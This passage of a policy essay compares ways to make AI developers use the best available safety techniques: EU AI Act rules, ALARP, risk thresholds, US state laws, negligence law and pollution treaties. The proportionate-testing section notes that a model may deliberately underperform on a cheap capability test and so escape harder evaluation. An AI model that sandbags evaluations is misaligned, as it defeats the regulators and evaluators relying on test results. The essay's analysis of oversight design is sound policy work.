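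The recital most helps a developer that finds a cheaper way to get the same protection, which developers already have a reason to look for. It helps less if the new method is safer but costs more. Such a method also advances the state of the art, but the sentence on alternative means requires "greater efficiency", and the inventor would find the higher cost harder to avoid if others adopted the method. The recital could therefore encourage the kind of invention that Popp found before 1990. It also requires the provider to demonstrate its results, which again raises the question of who certifies a new method.

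Recital (f) reflects the broader principle of technological neutrality, under which the law sets an aim without favouring a particular technical design. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that setting principles, and having companies work with regulators to put them into practice, allows more than one way to comply and can lower costs. They criticise the Act's training-compute thresholds as a departure from neutrality, because smaller specialised models and other technical advances may make computation a poor guide to risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters but are not responsible for its conclusions.

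The scrubber study also recommends that regulators set flexible rules that leave room for competing technologies and are strict enough to make invention necessary. But flexibility works only if the regulator can tell when a developer has substituted a worse filter.

### Would a developer hide a safety finding?

No study has measured how often AI developers hide safety findings, and hidden findings are hard to count. Developers do publish some findings that competitors could learn from, such as Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, released in January 2025. But Article 55 did not apply until that August, so the paper is weak evidence of what developers will do when publishing may increase their legal duties.

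Whether a developer publishes a finding also depends on what it found. A developer that invents a better filter may win customers by announcing it. Revealing a better test is riskier, because competitors and the AI Office may use it to find a dangerous ability in the developer's own model. Publishing evidence that a widely used safeguard fails warns other developers but may also help attackers, so the developer can reasonably tell the AI Office and affected companies first and publish the details later.

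A patent lets an inventor publish a method and still charge for it. Patents work less well for a filter that runs on a competitor's servers, because the patent owner can't easily see whether the competitor has copied it. If the owner refuses to license the patent, it is harder to argue that the method should be treated as available.

A developer can avoid the ratchet effect by keeping a new safety method secret, because the AI Office can't fairly require competitors to use a method they can't obtain. The developer may then use a better filter on its own models without raising the legal standard for anyone.

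Competition law can make sharing difficult even for willing companies. In the 1960s, the US government accused carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The case ended in 1969 with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement, that barred them from sharing pollution-control research. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how this created an "information vacuum" just when EPA needed to know what the industry could achieve. The agency held hearings and made its own technical assessments between 1972 and 1975.

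AI developers could face the same suspicion if they agreed among themselves how good a filter had to be. Sharing a test is easier to defend, since each developer can still compete for the best result. Recital (e) of the Code encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, within the limits of EU law. Meyers and colleagues propose a system for sharing incident information, with standard report forms and safeguards for trade secrets, security and competition.

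### When a weak rule reduces safety

A safety duty can also weaken the incentives of companies it doesn't cover. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that contribute to one product. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the developer invests in safety, followed by the specialist. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

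In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and each further unit of safety costs a company more than the last. Suppose each company receives 2 per unit of final safety, and its cost is the square of the units it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit, because adding more would cost more than it earned. Final safety is 2, and each company makes a profit of 2 × 2 − 1² = 3. The table shows this invented example under different rules.

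| Minimum safety | Units the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist only | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 for the specialist only | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 2 for the developer, 4 for the specialist | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the specialist must meet a minimum safety level of 1.8, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist has to bring the product up to that level or leave the market. The product ends up less safe than without the rule. A stricter minimum for the specialist raises safety but takes away the specialist's profit. If strict rules bind both companies, each can rely on the other to invest, and both earn more than without regulation.

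Laufer and colleagues found a similar effect with one developer and three specialists. A minimum for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three uses, and adding a minimum for the developer prevented the reduction. They prove that a minimum for specialists alone backfires in a wide range of cases if, without regulation, the developer would invest something in safety and the specialist would make a profit.

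The result depends on some strong assumptions. The economic model treats safety as a single quantity that both companies can supply, and the specialist can only add to what the developer has done. In practice, a specialist that retrains an AI model may weaken its safeguards, and may be unable to repair a flaw in the original. Two other assumptions are that both companies comply fully and, in the simple version, that customers pay more for a safer product. Customers may not pay more if the danger is to other people.

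The EU has mostly avoided the arrangement that backfires, since Article 55 already applies to the developers of the most capable models. But Article 55 does not cover less capable general-purpose models. When the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, a company that builds recruitment software on such a model will have to meet safety requirements that the model's developer does not. The developer would have the most reason to leave the safety work to its customer in this case.

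### Rewarding inventors

Several policies could make Larkfield more willing to develop or reveal its expensive filter. The table uses the earlier case, with no patent and no risk of exposure, in which publishing would cost Larkfield an expected €4 million.

| Policy | Effect on Larkfield | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for disclosure | More than €4 million makes publishing worthwhile | The government may pay for findings that companies would have published anyway |
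| Temporary exemption for the inventor | Four years without the duty cut its own cost to €2 million, so it breaks even | The company that knows the filter best may not use it |
| Fee for attacks that succeed in tests | The filter saves money even if no law requires it | Developers may design filters to pass the test |
| Liability for harm | The filter lowers the compensation Larkfield expects to pay | A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns |

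Under US law, EPA leaves out very recent improvements when it sets minimum standards for hazardous air pollutants, which gives inventors limited protection. A similar delay for AI would let a developer try a better filter without immediately raising the requirement for itself and everyone else. Such a delay would be safer than exempting the inventor from using a filter that has already proved better.

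A fee would reward improvement beyond the legal minimum, as emissions trading did. Suppose Larkfield's present filter lets through ten of 100 test attacks and the new one lets through two. If Larkfield paid a fee of €1.5 million over five years for each test attack that got through, the new filter would save €12 million in fees and cost €10 million to run, so Larkfield would use it without being told to. But it might keep the design secret, because competitors that copied the filter would save on fees too. A payment for disclosing the design could therefore be a useful addition to the fee.

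Liability has a similar effect on the use of safety methods, but it may discourage companies from disclosing better ones. If a company can defend itself by showing that it followed the state of the art, it has a reason not to prove that a better method exists. Courts could limit this defence to companies that had told the regulator about their own relevant findings.

Taylor and colleagues suggest revising standards on a fixed schedule, perhaps every five years, so that companies keep inventing because they expect the standards to tighten. AI would need a much shorter interval, but if a developer published a method soon after one revision, no one could be required to use it until the next. The drawback is that competitors could also wait until then to adopt it.

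## Is the best available technique enough, and when may a developer use less?

A developer can use the best available filter and still release a dangerous model, because "best available" compares the filter with other filters, not with an acceptable level of risk. If the best filter stops 98 of every 100 attempts to get help with a pathogen, and people make 10,000 attempts, 200 will succeed even though the developer has complied with the law.

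### The second test in environmental law

Pollution law has the same gap. Suppose a small river can safely absorb 20 kilograms of a toxic metal a day, and ten factories each discharge 5 kilograms a day after installing the best available treatment. All ten meet their technology-based limits, yet the river receives 50 kilograms a day.

The US Clean Water Act therefore adds a second test. States set quality standards for their waters, and a factory's permit must be stricter than the technology-based limit where those standards require it. If a river still fails the standards, regulators calculate the total daily load of the pollutant it can take and divide that among the sources. Each factory in the example might be allowed 2 kilograms. If no available treatment achieves that, the factory has to produce less or stop discharging into the river.

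Section 112(f) of the Clean Air Act sets the second test for hazardous air pollutants. EPA must review the remaining risk within eight years of setting technology-based standards for a category of plants, and tighten the standards if that is necessary to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety". EPA generally treats a lifetime cancer risk above about 100 in a million for the most exposed person as unacceptable, regardless of the cost of reducing it. Below that level, EPA considers cost when deciding how much further to reduce the risk.

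The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive has a similar rule. If an environmental quality standard, such as a limit on a pollutant in a lake, requires more than BAT can achieve, the permit must include additional measures.

Regulators can sample a river or model the air around a factory, but they have no comparable way to measure the risk from an AI model. They also cannot wait eight years to review a model that people can download.

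### Commitment 4

The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) applies its second test before release. Under Commitment 4, a provider may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the Code requires the provider to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations and reassess the risks. A provider that has found the remaining risk unacceptable therefore cannot justify proceeding by showing that it runs the best available filter.

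The provider must also leave a safety margin to allow for tests that miss some of the model's abilities, abilities that improve after the assessment, and users who bypass the safeguards. In the earlier example, Larkfield's model solved 72 of 100 laboratory tasks. If Larkfield's most dangerous tier began at 80 tasks, a margin of ten tasks would put the model in that tier.

But Larkfield decides where the tier begins and how wide the margin is. The Code requires it to justify its criteria, and to explain in its Model Report why the risk is acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. Larkfield must also say whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision, but it doesn't have to let them. The Code doesn't set a maximum probability of harm, so two providers with equally dangerous models could both follow the procedure and reach opposite decisions.

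Each provider also considers only the risk from its own model. As in the example of the ten factories, ten providers might each accept a small risk of a biological attack without anyone deciding whether the combined risk is acceptable.

Regulators in older industries set such limits themselves. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite a US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits for AI too, because setting them means weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much mitigation should cost.

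They don't recommend relying mainly on such limits yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They suggest using the limits indirectly. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would push a model past that level, and use those capabilities as the trigger for safeguards. The Code's tiers resemble the last step, since providers must define them in terms of capabilities, but a provider can write the tiers without stating the level of risk behind them.

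### "Reasonably practicable"

Developers may instead object that the best technique costs far more than it is worth. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, the English Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A precaution can therefore be required even if it costs more than it saves.

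The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats this as the same test as reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through a harder case. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, which HSE values at about £37.1 million in 2003 prices. The chance is one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is therefore worth

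£37.1 million × 1/100,000 × 25 ≈ £9,300

An ordinary cost-benefit test would cap the required spending at the value of the benefit, but HSE multiplies that value by a "disproportion factor". HSE thinks the factor is unlikely to exceed 10 for this plant, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. There is no fixed formula for the factor, but as a rule of thumb HSE cites up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

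The ceiling depends heavily on the estimated chance of an explosion. If that chance were ten times as high, the ceiling would be £930,000. HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, and that a company can't refuse a measure because its cost exceeds the ceiling by a smaller factor than that. A measure costing £200,000, about twice the original ceiling, might therefore still be required.

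AI makes this calculation much harder. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that their systems are safe, notes that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite. The paper presents ALARP as a way to ease the problem, but if the benefit of a precaution is infinite, no cost can be grossly disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to take every precaution that helps at all. So someone has to either put a finite value on the catastrophe or decide without the calculation.

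Several of HSE's other rules would matter for AI:

- A company's inability to pay doesn't count, so a small developer would have to meet the same test as a large one.
- Only the company's own costs count. If a filter refused medical students' questions, the harm to the students would matter only as far as it cost the developer business.
- A practice that the whole industry follows may still not be good enough. The Code's "best practice", by contrast, depends on what providers accept.
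- A cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk, however expensive it would be to reduce.

The European Commission has resisted this approach for medical devices. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that the Commission objected in 2010 to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and that the revised text required them to reduce risks "as far as possible" regardless of economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then said they were unsure when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised companies to put their cost calculations in a separate document.

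The Commission's draft of the AI Act used the same phrase for high-risk systems. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that ALARP would be more honest, because companies will consider cost anyway and should have to show their reasoning. The final Act uses "as far as technically feasible" instead. It sets a second test for high-risk systems too, requiring the remaining risk to be acceptable, but gives no figure for acceptable risk.

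### Proportionate testing

In EU law, the principle of proportionality limits what a regulator can demand. If the AI Office requires a test, the requirement must be suitable for its purpose and necessary, meaning that nothing less burdensome would work equally well, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. A provider can challenge an expensive test on these three grounds.

In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the conditions to model evaluations. Several of them work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity. They consider a test suitable if it is realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. They count both the resources a test takes and its intrusion on the provider's business as burdens.

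Their example is the risk that a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three tests:

| Test | What the model must do | Burden | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being given the relevant code | Low | Failure is reassuring, but success is only a weak sign of danger |
| BountyBench | Complete varied tasks in conditions closer to an expert's work | Higher, with several systems to set up | How far the model gets, and where it fails |
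| CyberGym | Find and exploit many different flaws from start to finish | Apparently the highest | The most realistic and statistically reliable picture |

All three can be "necessary", because each can reach a level of reliability that the others can't reach with less effort. The regulator could start with the easiest and demand a harder one only if the model succeeded or other evidence suggested danger. The JRC, the Commission's research service, likewise recommends costly safety tests only for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses.

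This would avoid much unnecessary testing of weaker models. But a model may fail the cheap test because it is deliberately underperforming or because staff haven't brought out its full abilities, and it would then be wrongly spared the expensive one. Mougan and colleagues partly address this by giving considerable weight to continued testing until evaluators are confident in their estimate. For the most capable models, that will often mean going straight to the harder tests.

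The case for having the regulator weigh the burden against the provider's size and capacity is weaker. HSE refuses to do this when it applies ALARP. A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. Giving small companies money or access to a shared testing service would ease their burden without lowering the standard.

### Three designs for one model

A regulator could require the best technique, set a limit on risk, or do both. Suppose the limit for Larkfield's model is a yearly chance of 10 in 100,000 that somebody uses it in a biological attack. An ordinary filter cuts the chance by 75 percent and the best filter cuts it by 90 percent. Larkfield always chooses the cheapest lawful option. The table shows what happens with different true risks and estimates. Its figures are invented and are yearly chances per 100,000.

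| True risk without a filter | Estimate | Best technique alone | Risk limit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | Released; true risk 40 | Not released | Not released |
| 400 | 40 | Released; true risk 40 | Released with the ordinary filter; true risk 100 | Released with the best filter; true risk 40 |
| 40 | 400 | Released; true risk 4 | Not released | Not released |
| 4 | 4 | Released; true risk 0.4 | Released without a filter; true risk 4 | Released with the best filter; true risk 0.4 |

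If the law requires only the best technique, Larkfield may release a model at four times the tolerable risk, even when everybody knows the correct figure. If the law sets only a risk limit, an estimate ten times too low does more damage, because Larkfield then also doesn't have to use the better filter. Requiring both keeps the true risk at 40 in that case, which is still too high. The combined rule also blocks a safe model if the estimate is ten times too high.

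A provider that estimates its own risk is more likely to underestimate it than to overestimate it. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit can give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, which is a good reason not to rely on a limit alone.

In the last row, a duty to use the best filter may be wasteful. If an attack would cost €10 billion, cutting the chance from 4 to 0.4 in 100,000 is worth €360,000 a year, while the filter costs €2 million. Under ALARP, Larkfield could leave it out if the disproportion factor were 3, but not if it were 10. However, this exception makes the duty depend on risk estimates again. If the true risk were 40 in 100,000, the filter would be worth €3.6 million a year, and leaving it out would be a mistake on any test.

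British nuclear sites already work under a combination of this kind. The UK Government's *Ways of Working* (2025) explains that operators must keep risks to people as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), use the best available techniques (BAT) to protect the environment, and stay within fixed limits on radiation doses and discharges. Of the two flexible duties, ALARP compares the risk with what the operator would sacrifice to reduce it, whereas BAT also covers wider social, economic and environmental effects.

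Operators complained that it was hard to know when they had produced enough evidence, and that cautious assumptions accumulated and caused delays. Under the guidance, effort should be proportionate to the actual risk of harm, but the legal duties are unchanged. AI providers would probably have the same complaint and much less experience to help them resolve it.

### Acting before anyone can measure the risk

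The case for requiring the best available technique is strongest while risk estimates are poor. A regulator can find out whether Larkfield's filter stops as many test attacks as a competitor's without knowing how likely a biological attack is. Waiting for a reliable estimate could delay any requirement for years, as it did for hazardous air pollutants in the US.

One objection is that a duty to use the best available technique can permit a risk that nobody has judged acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino warned that a vague "state of the art" standard could end up determining how much risk society bears. They pointed to a 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, to keep up with OpenAI. A legal standard based on what such companies do can weaken without any public decision.

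This reply is convincing against a technique duty on its own, but it doesn't show that regulators should drop the duty until they can measure risk. They could add a limit based on what a model can do. For example, the AI Office could announce that no provider should offer a model for download if tests show that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, however good its filter. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and testers could still miss the ability. But the regulator would set the limit publicly, and a provider couldn't change it to suit its next release.

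## Are developers outside the EU under a similar duty, and could a treaty create one?

American AI laws do not require developers to use the best available safety techniques. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer decides how demanding its framework will be. A court in a negligence case could hold a developer to a higher standard, but only after harm has occurred. Internationally, two pollution treaties already oblige states to require best available techniques (BAT) at new plants.

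### Three state laws

The three laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

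California legislated first, in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The first is incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could comply by explaining that it had studied the leading standards and adopted two of them. It must also describe how it approaches applying mitigations, but the Act sets no standard for how well they must work. The Act defines a framework as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a framework that describes a weak filter would probably qualify, though a statement that the company does nothing probably would not.

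New York's original RAISE Act went further. It required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection resembles the fair-notice argument against open wording in the EU. The legislature responded by removing the duty, though it could have had a regulator define "reasonable" instead.

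The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle standards and best practices, which makes vague answers riskier but still doesn't require them to adopt any particular standard. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. That power would be a doubtful basis for setting a minimum standard for how well a filter must work.

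Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to require an outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer that faithfully follows undemanding rules should pass.

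| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Standards and best practices | Describe the approach | Describe the handling in detail | Describe the approach |
| Duty to use the best technique | None | None | None |
| Yearly outside audit | None | None | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
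| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A law that enforces a company's own promises can punish the more careful company. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, promises in its framework to run a filter that stops 95 of every 100 test attacks, but runs one that stops only 90. Larkfield has broken California law, while a competitor that promised "appropriate filtering" and stops 60 probably hasn't. Larkfield could have avoided the violation by lowering its promise first. All three laws allow this if the developer publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

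The laws make it easier to compare companies, and a legislature that can't yet define good practice may reasonably start by collecting descriptions of it. But the penalties are small compared with the fines available under the AI Act.

### The claim that no law requires adequate safety

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in August 2026 that no existing law or current proposal requires developers' practices to "adequately address the risks inherent in frontier AI development". This is accurate about the three state AI laws, which require a developer to have a framework and follow it but set no minimum for what the framework must achieve.

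The claim is too broad as a statement about all law. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe them, and the AI Office can reject a provider's judgement and fine the provider. The Act leaves "adequate" undefined, and signatories to the Code of Practice write their own criteria for acceptable risk. But a provider that fully followed a plainly inadequate framework could still be in breach in the EU, but not in California.

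The part about proposals is also debatable. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. Under the proposal, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. If the tests covered safeguards as well as dangerous abilities, they would impose a form of adequacy requirement.

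The US government has also intervened in model releases without a published standard. According to ARI, in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. A developer in that position can't look up which safeguard would have allowed the release.

### Loosened commitments

ARI supports its argument by pointing out that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. It gives no examples, but the companies' published policies contain several.

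In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles severe risks. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The revision also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies, such as its rules on political uses. Google DeepMind added its clause on competitors' models, described earlier, in September.

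Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

These reasons are mostly about competitors. If the companies are sincere, a duty binding all of them would remove much of the case for loosening. A sceptic can reply that the argument also suits the companies commercially, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive matters more. Either way, the state laws would not have prevented the changes, because they let a company cite its competitors' weaker safeguards as its published justification.

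### Federal proposals

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is the closest American proposal to a BAT duty. It would cover developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their frameworks, drawing on company practice, government analysis and independent research, and would raise them periodically. The regulator would consider what has been proven feasible, but would not tie the minimum to average or best industry practice. It could therefore require every developer to match the leader's filter, or to do better than the leader if the risk demanded it.

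ARI separates two questions that the Illinois audit combines or omits. The first, compliance assurance, is whether a developer follows its framework, and government-accredited private firms might eventually do some of this checking. The second, adequacy assurance, is whether the framework meets the federal standard, and only the government could decide that. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a mitigation was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a developer's activities for 72 hours and then ask a court for an extension.

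The plan could discourage companies from revealing better methods (the ratchet effect discussed earlier), although its government examiners and whistleblower protections would make those methods harder to hide. It also bars the regulator from lowering the safety margin between cycles, but there is no agreed way to measure that margin. The regulator may still relax a technical requirement if the margin stays the same.

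According to Khan, OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would write what the state laws have in common into federal law and override state rules on the same risks. Companies would have to implement "appropriate safeguards" and explain why the remaining risks were appropriately managed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would evaluate models before release, but it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Private auditors would check compliance, including whether the developer had implemented its own framework.

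Khan's most serious criticism is that if Congress cancelled state laws before agreed tests were ready, developers would for a time be under neither an effective state law nor a working federal one. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while agreed tests for loss of control or self-improving AI may take years to develop. Khan also questions the need to create a private auditing industry for about five leading companies, since government examiners could be faster and more independent.

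The bipartisan Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also relies on outside auditors. The federal government would license the auditors that large developers hire (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing should make the auditors more competent and independent, but it would improve safety techniques only if they had a demanding standard to apply.

### The White House accord

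Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It also covers protection against AI gaining unintended access to other systems, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

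*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for board reviews and control standards. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work up to a month before those standards exist.

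Internal controls usually concern who checks and approves a decision, so the standards may improve governance without affecting how good a filter has to be. The standards could still have legal effects. If six leading developers adopt the same controls, a state official could call them an industry-consensus best practice and ask why another company's framework doesn't address them. A large developer that falsely claimed to follow the accord might also violate the state laws' ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the commitments into binding rules.

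### *The T.J. Hooper*

State negligence law already applies to AI developers, and all three state AI laws leave other legal duties intact. A person who sues for negligence must generally prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less than reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof of it.

The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed a storm warning. Other tugs whose crews heard it took shelter. The tugs' owner argued that coastal carriers did not generally supply radios, and Judge Learned Hand accepted that only one company did. He still held the tugs unseaworthy. He wrote that a whole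 industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must finally decide what precautions are required. Radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and their benefit was obvious.

A victim could use the same reasoning against an AI developer. Suppose one company runs a filter for $2 million a year, and experts testify that it would cut a competitor's yearly chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected saving is

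$10 billion × 3/10,000 = $3 million a year

Under a formula that Hand proposed in a later case, it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The victim can use the leader's experience as evidence that the filter exists, works on a commercial model and has a known price. Such evidence should be easier to find in the frameworks that state laws require companies to publish.

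The case doesn't automatically require every developer to use the leading developer's technique. Judges and juries decide negligence one case at a time, so another court could rule differently on the same filter. Radios were also more common than Hand's account suggests. The trial judge had found that most coastal tugs carried them, though the sets usually belonged to the crew. A court might hesitate to call a developer negligent for lacking a filter that one competitor introduced last month.

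Causation is also difficult to prove. Suppose a developer's old filter stops 90 of every 100 attacks, and a better one would stop those 90 and eight of the remaining ten. A victim of one of those ten attacks could show an 80 percent chance that the better filter would have prevented it, well above the usual threshold of "more likely than not". But if the old filter stops 95 attacks and the better one would stop those and two of the remaining five, the chance is only 40 percent, and the claim would normally fail. Negligence law can therefore give developers a reason to close large gaps in quality but little reason to close small ones. The developer would also argue that the attacker, a criminal acting independently, was the real cause.

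Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, while the company's is at most $5 million. A safeguard that halves the chance for $10 million a year saves society $50 million but saves the company at most $2.5 million, so liability alone doesn't give the company a financial reason to use it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but few insurers could cover a loss on that scale, and some catastrophes would leave nobody able to sue.

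### Best-technique duties in two treaties

A treaty could require governments to impose safety standards before harm occurs. The 2001 Stockholm Convention does this for certain toxic chemicals that persist in the environment for years. Its Article 5 and Annex C cover those produced unintentionally, such as dioxins from burning waste. Article 8 of the 2013 Minamata Convention covers mercury emissions into the air from coal-fired power plants and industrial boilers, metal smelting, waste incineration and cement making.

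| | Stockholm, Article 5 and Annex C | Minamata, Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| New plants | The state must require BAT in the main listed categories within four years | The state must require BAT and best environmental practices within five years |
| Existing plants | The state must promote BAT | The state must choose at least one of five measures within ten years |
| Emission limits instead of named techniques | Allowed | Allowed |

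Each period starts when the treaty takes effect for that country. The five measures in the Minamata Convention include an emission limit, a national reduction target and the best available techniques (BAT), so a government can comply without ever requiring BAT at its old plants.

The Stockholm definition of an "available" technique is very close to the EU's. The Minamata definition gives governments more freedom. Under it, availability depends on economic and technical considerations for a particular country or even a particular plant, and the government decides whether an operator has access to a technique. A filter that counts as available to a smelter in Germany may therefore not count as available to an identical smelter in a poorer country.

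Both treaties also provide money and technical help. The Stockholm Convention states that how far developing countries carry out their duties will depend on whether richer countries supply the promised funds and technology. Poorer countries would probably not have joined on other terms, but they can then use a shortage of funds as an excuse for missing the standard.

Expert groups draft detailed guidance on techniques, and the member states adopt it together. The Stockholm guidelines, adopted in 2007, associate good waste incinerators with dioxin emissions below 0.1 nanograms per cubic metre. Governments must consider the guidance but don't have to copy its figures into national law. The Minamata states could adopt their guidance in September 2017, only weeks after the treaty took effect, because experts had started work on it early.

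Neither the Minamata Convention nor the Stockholm Convention provides for international factory inspections. Governments report on their own progress, and some report late or not at all. The Minamata Convention has had a 15-member compliance committee from the start, with a mandate to help countries more than to punish them. The parties to the Stockholm Convention argued about a similar procedure for almost two decades after it took effect, and agreed on one only in 2023.

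Evidence that the treaties reduce pollution is mixed. EPA's inventory of dioxin sources shows that US releases fell by about 90 percent between 1987 and 2000, mainly because of stricter rules for incinerators. This is good evidence that requirements based on better technology can work, but the drop predates the Stockholm Convention, which the United States has never ratified. Surveys of breast milk have found declining dioxin levels in many countries since 2000, though in Europe the decline began earlier. It is too soon to judge the mercury treaty. A UN assessment found that mercury emissions to air rose by about 20 percent between 2010 and 2015, before the treaty took effect, and the first countries to join have until August 2027 to act on existing plants.

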